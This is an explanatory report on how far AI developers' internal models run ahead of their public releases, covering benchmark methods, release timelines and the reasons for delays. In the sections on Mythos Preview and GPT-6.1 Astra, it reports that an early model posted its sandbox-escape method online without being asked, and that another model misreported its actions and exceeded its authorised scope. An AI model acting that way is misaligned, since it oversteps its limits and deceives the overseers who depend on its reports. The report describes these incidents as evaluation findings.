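# The gap between AI developers' internal models and the models they release

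## What the gap is and how it can be measured

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use new models internally before releasing them to the public. Weeks or months may pass between a model's first internal use and its release, and some models are never released. People outside these companies therefore judge the state of AI by models that may be less capable than the best ones in existence. Researchers disagree about how large this gap is and whether it is growing, partly because only the developers have some of the relevant facts and partly because people use "the gap" to mean different things when they measure it.

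### From training to general release

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the long first stage, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further to shape the model for tasks, using example answers, ratings of the model's own answers, and practice on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Only the developer's staff, and often only some of them, can see the model during this time. They can learn how good it is before training ends by saving and testing intermediate versions.

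Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, for example to write code or run research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". This use can be ordinary engineering work. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that company engineers used the new models before release to finish software migrations that Anthropic calls otherwise infeasible.

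Outside testers may get access to a model before its release. For Fable 5.2, they included the UK government's AI Security Institute, the evaluator Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Testers don't always get the same version as customers. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had an early version that was stronger at AI research and development than the one Anthropic released. Because a developer can keep changing a model until release, "the end of training" is not a precise date, and anyone who measures the gap in months has to choose a version to count from.

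In a limited release, only selected customers, partners or government bodies get access. For example, OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A general release opens a model to any paying or free user through a product or a programming interface. Independent researchers can then test it without asking the developer for special access.

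Not every model passes through these stages in order, and a model can stop at any of them. For example, Anthropic gave Fable 5.2 a general release and Mythos 5.2 a limited release on the same day, and both use the same underlying model.

### Release interval, capability gap and time lag

A model's *release interval* is the time between two dates, the end of its training and its general release. The *capability gap* is the difference in measured ability, at one moment, between the best internal model and the best generally released one. The *time lag* expresses this gap as the number of months since the best internal model was only as capable as today's best generally released model.

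In the simplest case, the time lag between public and internal models equals the interval between the end of a model's training and its general release. Ability can be measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. The research organisation Epoch AI, which produces the index, estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. If internal models improve at exactly that pace and each one goes on general release four months after its training ends, today's best public model is the best internal model of four months ago. The time lag is then four months, and the capability gap is 15 × 4/12, or 5 points.

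If progress doubles to 30 points a year while the release interval and the lag both stay at four months, the gap is 30 × 4/12, or 10 points. It doubles even though no developer holds anything back longer. If *I(t)* is the ability of the best internal model at time *t* and *d* is the release interval, the gap is *I(t)* − *I(t − d)*. At a steady pace *r*, this equals *r* × *d*.

| Case | Release interval | Time lag | Capability gap |
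|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year, steady releases | 4 months | 4 months | 5 points |
| 30 points a year, steady releases | 4 months | 4 months | 10 points |
| 30 points a year, releases twice as prompt | 2 months | 2 months | 5 points |
| 15 points a year, after six months without a release | 4 months (for models already out) | 10 months | 12.5 points |

The last row shows why release dates alone can mislead. A model that is never released has no release interval, so it is left out of any average of intervals, even though the lag and the gap keep growing.

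Something close to the doubling in this example has already happened. Before April 2024 the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year, so a four-month interval would have meant a gap of under 3 points, compared with 5 since then. Epoch computes these rates from released models, so if internal models have been improving faster, the true gap is larger than these figures and is widening.

Real models also arrive in steps. A developer might finish a model every three months, each 3.75 points better than the last, and release each one four months after finishing it. On release day, the developer has already had a better model internally for a month, so the gap is 3.75 points. Two months later it finishes another model and the gap rises to 7.5 points, then falls back to 3.75 with the next release a month after that. The average gap is still 5 points, but a measurement on a single day can be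 double the one taken a month earlier.

The size of the gap also depends on which companies' models are compared. One company may have an internal model that is far ahead of its own products but no better than what a rival already sells. That company has a large gap, but the industry as a whole may have almost none.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark can be used to compare models for long, because they soon score near 100% and further improvement no longer shows. ECI avoids this problem by combining benchmarks, 41 of them in Epoch AI's overview of the index. The method comes from the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch owns and runs the index.

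Each benchmark gets an S-shaped curve that links a model's general ability to its expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *a* the steepness of the curve. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A statistical procedure infers both the difficulties and the abilities from the scores of models tested on several of the same benchmarks. If models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one did much worse on the hard one, the procedure gives a new model tested only on the hard one a higher ability than it would for the same score on the easy one.

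The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. Scores are meaningful relative to one another, and in theory a 10-point jump is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. If that relation still holds, the 5-point gap in the steady example means that staff have a model that can handle tasks twice as long as the public's model can, and a 10-point gap means four times as long.

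A 5-point gap is not much larger than the error in the scores. In Epoch AI's table of frontier models, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) reports that this method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

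Scores also change because Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results come in. Lee reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Bogaart and colleagues listed it at 169 in their November figures. Comparing scores from different editions of the index could create or erase more than half of a 5-point gap.

The gap can also vary by skill, which a single number doesn't show. By Lee's figures, Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. If OpenAI had kept Astra internal while Fable 5.1 was the best model on sale, the gap would have been 2 points overall and minus 3 in software engineering. The software engineering gap would matter to anyone worried about AI systems that do AI research, because much of that work is programming.

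Other weaknesses come from the benchmarks. Developers can tune models to do well on popular tests, and a specialised model may get a low ECI score while being very good in its own field. A top score also does not mean that a model is competent at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

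The largest limitation of Epoch's scores for measuring this gap is that they leave out most unreleased models. Epoch needs at least four benchmark results to score a model, and outsiders can rarely get that many for a model they cannot use. For example, one of Epoch's data tables lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as "Unreleased" and leaves its score blank. Developers can score their own unreleased models, either by log-perplexity (how badly a model predicts held-out text) or on an in-house index such as Anthropic's AECI. However, according to *Epoch AI*, a set of personal notes by hugobowne, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

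### The gap is more than the weights

Two people can get quite different work out of the same weights, partly because one may have more computing power. OpenAI sells some of its models in a "Pro" version that uses more computation on each answer. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 and plain GPT-5.5, released the same day, scores 158.7. Three points is about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. The error ranges overlap, but the Pro versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also score higher than the plain ones, by about 2 points each. This suggests how much a developer could add by spending more per task than its customers care to pay for, though it doesn't measure what staff have, since both versions are on sale.

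Hindustan Times describes an example of such spending at Anthropic, where an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model directed more than 1,000 subagents (helper processes that each did part of the job) around the clock for eight days, and the resulting system boots on a laptop. A customer could in principle do the same run but would have to pay list price.

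The software around a model, called a scaffold, matters at least as much. It controls which files the model can open, which programs it can run and what happens when it makes a mistake. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports on an Epoch analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's result by up to 11 percentage points, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Staff with a better scaffold than the public's may therefore have a considerable advantage from the day of release, even when both use the same model.

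Safeguards, the filters and refusals that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, can also create a gap. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards. Fable has strong ones in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos, which is for vetted organisations, has fewer. Filters also block some harmless requests. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1 did, which implies that the earlier model blocked a fair number. Staff who work without the filters have a more useful model than the public for legitimate tasks that the filters would block, even when the weights are identical.

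A figure for the capability gap is incomplete unless it comes with the set-up used for each model. Comparing an internal model with internal tools to a public model with public tools shows what developers and the public can each do. Giving both models the same tools isolates the contribution of the weights. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they may give very different results.

### The lag of open-weight models is a different quantity

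Readers may have seen a four-month figure for a different gap, the one between open-weight and closed models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whereas customers can use a closed model only through services run by its developer or the developer's partners. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

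That comparison covers only public models. It measures how long it takes for a freely downloadable model to match a released closed model, not how capable closed developers' internal models are. Epoch acknowledges as a limitation of the study that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The gap between internal models and closed releases adds to the gap between closed releases and open-weight models. If internal models were 5 points ahead of the best closed release, and that release were 8 points ahead of the best open-weight model, the internal models would be 13 points ahead of the open-weight model.

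The study also shows how much a lag depends on the rule for "caught up". At 15 points a year, an 8-point gap should take more than six months to close, but the reported lag is four months because the test was lenient. Epoch resampled the benchmark data many times and treated an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. Estimating a time lag for internal models requires the same choice of rule, which can change the result by half.

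### The best released models in December 2026

The released models in the comparison changed almost completely in ten days of November. According to TecAdmin's list, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174, and Hong lists it and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on that index. PYMNTS reports that Fable 5.2 also overtook Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65.

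The November record also allows a rough estimate of the capability gap. On 8 November, GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI score of any released model, at 169. Anthropic already had Fable 5.2, which scored 174 and went on sale the next day. If the internal version on 8 November was as good as the released one, the gap was at least about 5 points, give or take the few points of error in each score. This is a minimum because better unreleased models may have existed. According to thezvi, Anthropic had at least one other candidate, an internal model labelled Model 4 in METR's report. He judges it reasonably close in capability to the model behind Fable 5.2.

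## How long past models existed before their release

Some models existed for months before the public could use them, but developers have published too few dates to show whether the wait is getting shorter. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, for six weeks before selected organisations got access, and Anthropic never released that version to the public.

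### The dated record

Most of the dates below come from announcements and system cards, the reports on capabilities and risks that developers publish with their models. The GPT-4 dates come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the Mythos Preview dates from Anthropic's *System Card* of 7 April 2026, and the Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 dates from Anthropic's *System Card* of 9 June 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes that model's staged release. The GPT-2 dates come from The Decoder's news article *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, and the release months of o1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from the newsletter Understanding AI.

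| Model | End of training | First internal use | Limited release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (full version) | by February 2019 | | | November 2019 |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | | | 14 March 2023 |
| o1 | | | | December 2024 |
| GPT-5 | | | | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | | February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | 24 February 2026 (early version) | 7 April 2026 | never |
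| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (same weights) | | | 9 June 2026 (Mythos 5) | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 3 September 2026 | planned for the following days |

An empty cell means the date still needs to be checked, as do the dates for the first Claude, o3 and GPT-4.5, which the table leaves out. The developers may have published these dates. Only GPT-2, GPT-4 and Mythos Preview have both a starting date and some kind of release date.

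GPT-2 is the oldest and most public case. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights. In May it began releasing increasingly large versions, ending with the full one in November. The public knew the finished model existed but waited at least nine months for it. Outsiders did not learn how long they had waited for GPT-4 until its release.

### GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023

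GPT-4 "finished training in August of 2022", according to its system card, and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, about six and a half to seven and a half months later. A later passage dates OpenAI's work on GPT-4 and the deployment plan to "early August", which suggests the interval was closer to seven and a half months. "Training" most likely means pretraining here, since OpenAI kept changing the model until shortly before its release.

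In August OpenAI also began recruiting outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risk to look for harmful or unexpected behaviour. It eventually recruited more than 50. The experts struggled to use the raw pretrained model effectively, so OpenAI focused on a version called GPT-4-early, which it had fine-tuned (trained further on extra examples) to follow instructions. One group of testers, the Alignment Research Center, checked whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The center concluded that GPT-4 probably could not do so yet.

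Meanwhile, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 to refuse certain requests, such as direct requests for illicit advice, and to hallucinate (make things up) less often. It also trained classifiers, programs that flag particular kinds of text, to help it monitor use and enforce its rules. The experts then tested versions that had some of these changes, and OpenAI used their findings in the next round.

OpenAI says it spent six months making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned", and Fortune (2023) also reported six months of fine-tuning for safety and ease of use. OpenAI ran internal adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before releasing it, and had already tested several similar versions.

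OpenAI seems to have still been working on GPT-4 during the seven months before its release. To reduce hallucinations, it used data from earlier models such as ChatGPT, which opened to the public at the end of November 2022. Some of that data probably didn't exist in August 2022, when the wait began. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an early GPT-4, was still scolding its users in February 2023, which suggests that a well-behaved version came late.

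Even so, much of GPT-4's raw ability was probably already present in August. Jakub Pachocki, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the model's larger size and larger pretraining dataset seemed to explain part of its improved accuracy, according to Fortune. Both were fixed by the time pretraining ended. OpenAI also found many of the same limitations in the early and launch versions.

OpenAI's published improvement figures compare GPT-4 with an older model, so they don't show how much GPT-4 improved in the last months before its release. For example, the launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding made-up facts in general, and 29 points higher when it had to work from a given text. Without the August version's scores on those tests, August is a reasonable starting date for a gap in raw ability, but too early for a gap in usable products.

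### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, February to June 2026

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff could use a new model version as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. Anthropic saw signs during training that Mythos Preview would be very capable, so it kept the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours and gave it only to a small testing group. Specialists in alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), interpretability (how it works inside) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems.

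The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. Staff came to use it quite broadly, often with more freedom and less supervision than they had given earlier models. They also recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, an early version broke out of a secured computer, as instructed, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic adjusted the training several times to address such behaviour, so the model it released in April differed from the one staff had first used in February.

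During these weeks, Anthropic also shared early versions with some pilot users and gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations. A leak in March made the model's existence public. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned a general release of this version, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. He added that Anthropic decided how to launch it based on feedback from the early testing.

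The limited release came on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. More than 40 organisations got access to scan and secure their own code and open-source software. Anthropic later extended the programme, called Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations, according to the company's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

General users got a model of similar ability on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. This was nine weeks after the limited release of Mythos Preview in April and 15 weeks after staff first used it. Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as a new model, so it is not Mythos Preview with safeguards added. Mythos Preview therefore has no general release date, and the 15 weeks are how long the public waited for a model of the same class.

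Even that figure depends on the task. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a cybersecurity request, they pass it to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. For cybersecurity, then, the public got roughly Opus 4.8's ability on 9 June, not that of Mythos. In November 2026, Anthropic still reserved its most advanced cyber capabilities for vetted organisations. Counted from when staff first used Mythos Preview, the wait was six weeks for a Glasswing partner, 15 weeks for most general users and more than eight months for an unvetted security researcher.

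A release can also be reversed. According to Anthropic's product page, Mythos 5 was unavailable for a period, and the company then restored it for a set of US organisations with the US government's approval.

### No clear trend between generations

The waits for GPT-2, GPT-4 and Mythos-level ability aren't directly comparable, so their apparent shortening over time may not be a real trend. GPT-2's wait of at least nine months starts with a public announcement, while GPT-4's wait of about seven months starts with the end of training, probably pretraining. The wait of three and a half months for Mythos-level ability starts when staff first used a version that was already fit for work, and it ends with the release of a different model. Counting from the end of pretraining would lengthen it by an unknown amount.

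The step from pretraining to a usable model may have become faster, though the evidence is indirect. Around the time of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI had reportedly finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees to expect a "very strong model" in "a few weeks", according to The Decoder. GPT-4 took about seven months from the end of training to release. But Altman was forecasting the progress of a single model, and OpenAI could have a strong model internally before releasing it.

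Even if waits have halved since GPT-4, the public may be no closer to the best internal models, because models now improve faster. METR's time horizons, as reported by Understanding AI, allow a rough check:

- GPT-4 (March 2023) could complete tasks that take a human programmer 4 minutes, and o1 (December 2024) tasks that take 40 minutes. A tenfold rise in 21 months means a doubling every 6.3 months. At that pace, GPT-4's seven-month wait was worth about 1.1 doublings.
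- GPT-5 (August 2025) reached 3 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) 12 hours. A fourfold rise in six months means a doubling every three months. At that pace, the 15-week wait for Mythos-level ability was worth about 1.15 doublings.

The result is similar on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Seven months of progress at the earlier pace of 8 points a year is about 4.7 points, and 15 weeks at the later pace of 15 points a year is about 4.3. These calculations rest on a few models and assume steady progress, so the small differences aren't meaningful.

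### When training ends

OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it. It tested the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release. OpenAI therefore had a version of GPT-4 for about seven months before release, and had been testing the exact version it was about to sell for at least four days.

Measuring the capability gap requires knowing when a model became strong, and the Mythos card has some evidence on this. For its biology assessments, Anthropic ran expert testing and trials with human participants on an earlier snapshot, a copy saved partway through training, because these take longer than automated tests. It judged from automated tests that the snapshot's relevant abilities were comparable to those of the released model, so the last stretch of training added little ability, at least in biology. If the same holds in other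 fields, a capability gap can open well before a developer considers a model finished.

For a model such as o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning model", the end of pretraining could be much too early a date from which to measure the wait before release, because post-training on checkable problems can add a great deal of ability. A table that mixes reasoning models with other models would then make differences in training methods look like differences in how long companies wait.

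### Companies choose which dates to publish

OpenAI said when GPT-4 finished training, and Anthropic said when it first used Mythos Preview internally. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gives neither date. It mentions a test that uses software flaws from June to August 2026, which implies that some testing took place within weeks of the September launch but doesn't show when OpenAI first had the model.

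Companies have reasons to publish some dates and not others. OpenAI gives the August date for GPT-4 in a sentence about how it had been testing and improving the model since then, and it cites the six months of safety work when it discusses the risk of a race between developers. Anthropic gives its February date right after describing its new 24-hour review. Both dates support the company's claim to have been careful. A company that wants to hide the size of its lead from rivals or regulators has reason to publish no dates.

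This selection could bias the record in either direction. The known intervals are longer than is typical if companies mostly publish waits that make them look careful, and shorter if they leave out long waits that would reveal a large internal lead. Too few models have complete dates for the table to show which effect is larger.

Developers also publish these dates weeks or months late. OpenAI published GPT-4's August 2022 date in March 2023, and Anthropic published the 24 February date on 7 April. A table like the one above therefore can't show how long today's best internal models have existed.

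### Models that were never released

Leaving out unreleased models biases the average time to release downward, whereas the direction of the bias from selective disclosure is unknown. Suppose a developer finishes training five models on the same day, releases three of them after 2, 3 and 7 months, and never releases the other two. A year after training, the average for the released models is (2 + 3 + 7)/3, or 4 months. If the average includes the other two, which had gone unreleased for 12 months each by then, it is at least (2 + 3 + 7 + 12 + 12)/5, or 7.2 months, and it rises every month.

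The median is a better measure here. The five waits are 2, 3, 7, at least 12 and at least 12 months, so the median is 7 months whatever happens to the two unreleased models. The median for the released models alone is only 3 months. But outsiders can include unreleased models only if they know how many there are, and usually they don't.

The same omission can create a false trend. Suppose the developer trains five more models a year later and releases them after the same waits as the earlier five. Four months after training them, it has released only the ones with waits of 2 and 3 months, which average 2.5 months. The earlier group averaged 4 months, so the wait seems to have fallen by more than a third although it hasn't changed. Any comparison of recent models with older ones has this problem, because the recent models with long waits have not been released yet.

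METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic listed three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, and one that dated back to 2022, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the 2022 model's time unreleased counted as a wait, it would be nearly four years long and would dominate any average.

A failed experiment, or a model weaker than those already on sale, doesn't widen the capability gap however long it stays internal. The 2022 model may well be one of these, so it probably shouldn't count toward the gap. Mythos Preview is also left out of the average, but it scored 97.6% on the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad, while Opus 4.6, Anthropic's latest public model at the time, scored 42.3%, according to The Decoder.

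## Why developers delay or never release models

Developers have publicly explained several recent delays, mostly by citing safety. Test results support some of these explanations. In other cases, a commercial motive, such as the cost of running a model or the wish to protect a lead, fits the facts at least as well. The real reason affects the capability gap, because delays over dangerous abilities keep the strongest models from the public, while a model held back for disappointing results would have added little to what the public already had.

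### Dangerous capabilities

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 largely because of its hacking ability. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that the company announced the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a computer remotely. The 1,000 runs that found this and several other OpenBSD bugs cost $20,000 in computing power.

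In another test, the model exploited flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript 72% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded less than 1% of the time. This result overstates the practical danger, because Anthropic tested only one of the browser's several layers of defence. Most successes also relied on two bugs that now have patches, and without them the model usually made only partial progress. The flaws Mythos Preview had found elsewhere were a stronger reason for delay, since 99% of them had no patch yet. Project Glasswing, the limited release, gave the people who maintain important software time to fix these flaws before attackers could get a similar model.

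Accidents were another concern, because coding agents often run on a user's own computer, where a model with strong hacking skills could do much more damage than a weaker one. Anthropic warned its Glasswing partners not to use Mythos Preview where "reckless actions could lead to hard-to-reverse harms".

OpenAI has a written rule for dangerous models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of the following:

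- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI applied this rule to GPT-6 Astra before it was sure that the model had reached the threshold. On 7 August, the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Further tests confirmed that Astra had these capabilities. In one, it built a series of exploits that ran commands on a computer as soon as the computer's browser opened a certain file. On 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and acknowledged that "we have delayed parts of Astra's development and release".

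The release began two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. By then OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. As with Mythos, those abilities therefore stayed restricted for longer than the model itself.

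### Failed alignment tests

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 over safety concerns. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. In some internal tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do, without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

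OpenAI also had legal and political reasons to be careful. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The behaviour was also a commercial problem, since customers have little use for an agent that misreports its own work. Still, shelving the model was bad for business, as the news came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference and on the same day that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5. The safety explanation is therefore credible, though the legal pressure probably made a failed test harder to overlook.

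OpenAI planned to keep the base model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. If the result was GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November, the public waited roughly two to seven weeks longer than planned. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users. A model can therefore fall short of that standard and still be acceptable for internal use, which would widen the capability gap.

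GPT-6.1 Astra may not have been an isolated case. In August, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

### Cost and scarce computing power

Mythos Preview was expensive as well as dangerous. A draft announcement that Fortune obtained before the launch described it as "very expensive for us to serve". Anthropic charged Glasswing partners $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. Testers found it too slow for chat but very useful for tasks lasting many hours, which use the most computing power.

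Anthropic had little computing power to spare. Its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in mid-February to $30 billion in early April, and it had already reduced customers' usage limits during busy hours. Understanding AI concludes that the company probably couldn't have served Mythos Preview widely even if it had wanted to.

After releasing Fable 5 in June, Anthropic still sent general users' cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. An answer about cybersecurity needs no more computing power than an equally long answer about anything else, so the need for computing power can't explain this restriction. The wait before June is harder to explain, because Anthropic needed time both to build safeguards and to find more computing power, and either could have taken longer.

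Safeguards also use computing power, so the two reasons overlap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them. With a fixed supply of chips, that leaves about a sixth less computing power for running the models. OpenAI also monitors the released Astra model whenever it uses tools, which the company's *Safety overview* (2026) says comes at "significant compute cost".

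### Weak results

A developer may also drop a model because it isn't good enough to sell. Meta's Behemoth and Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro are possible examples, but the reasons in both cases still need checking. Outsiders may mistake such a model for a secret advance.

Companies have an incentive to encourage that mistake, since "too dangerous to release" is more flattering than "not good enough". Published test results help guard against it. Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed evidence of what Mythos Preview and Astra could do, and the public later got models of the same class. Without such evidence, readers can infer little about an unreleased model's capabilities from a claim that it is dangerous.

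### Fear of copying by rivals

Releasing a model gives competitors information about it. After OpenAI released o1, rivals copied the main ideas within months, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A developer that keeps its best model internal can use it for longer before others learn what is possible. The newsletter suggests that Anthropic may have had this in mind with Mythos Preview. It also says that in 2024 the company reportedly kept its larger Opus models for internal use while selling smaller ones.

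The evidence that Anthropic delays releases to prevent copying is circumstantial. Anthropic has blocked OpenAI and xAI from its coding product for breaking terms that forbid using Claude to train other models, which shows that it worries about copying, but not that it delays releases for that reason. Google and Microsoft, both competitors, got access to Mythos Preview through Glasswing. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work, which would make copying harder but wouldn't stop them from learning how good the model was.

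A lead can also delay a release for safety reasons. Under one of Anthropic's written policies, if no other company has released a model with "significant capabilities", Anthropic will delay its own until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead. This is presumably because withholding a dangerous model protects the public less once a rival sells an equivalent. A company trying to protect its lead could delay a release for just as long, so outsiders can't tell which reason applies from the release date alone.

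Keeping a model internal doesn't remove the separate risk of theft, because a thief could still steal its weights. A developer worried about theft therefore has more reason to improve its security before training the model than to withhold the model afterward.

### Requests and orders from the US government

In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The request came from the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology policy office. An unnamed source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

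OpenAI complied with the request, but Altman told employees in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". He hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a "couple of weeks later". That month President Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary testing process for new models, which could make such requests routine.

The government had already gone further with Anthropic. After what Axios calls "a rare Commerce Department directive", the company revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was already on general release, so this was a withdrawal rather than a delay. If Anthropic's staff kept using the models, the gap between what they and the company's customers could use widened even without a new model.

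### Regional regulation

A model can also be available in the United States but not in Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by researchers at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers compared the EU and UK releases with the US ones and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release.

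| Measure | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay in access to the model ranked highest on the ECI | 71 days, for one model's web app | none |

The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The percentages imply about 41 cases in the EU and 26 in the UK, so the total seems to count a model twice if it was delayed or not released in both places. In nine cases the main cause seems to have been something else, such as scarce computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready.

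Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier to release, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Products that handle images, sound or live video seem to have faced more difficulty than text products. The EU and UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU enforced its rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models.

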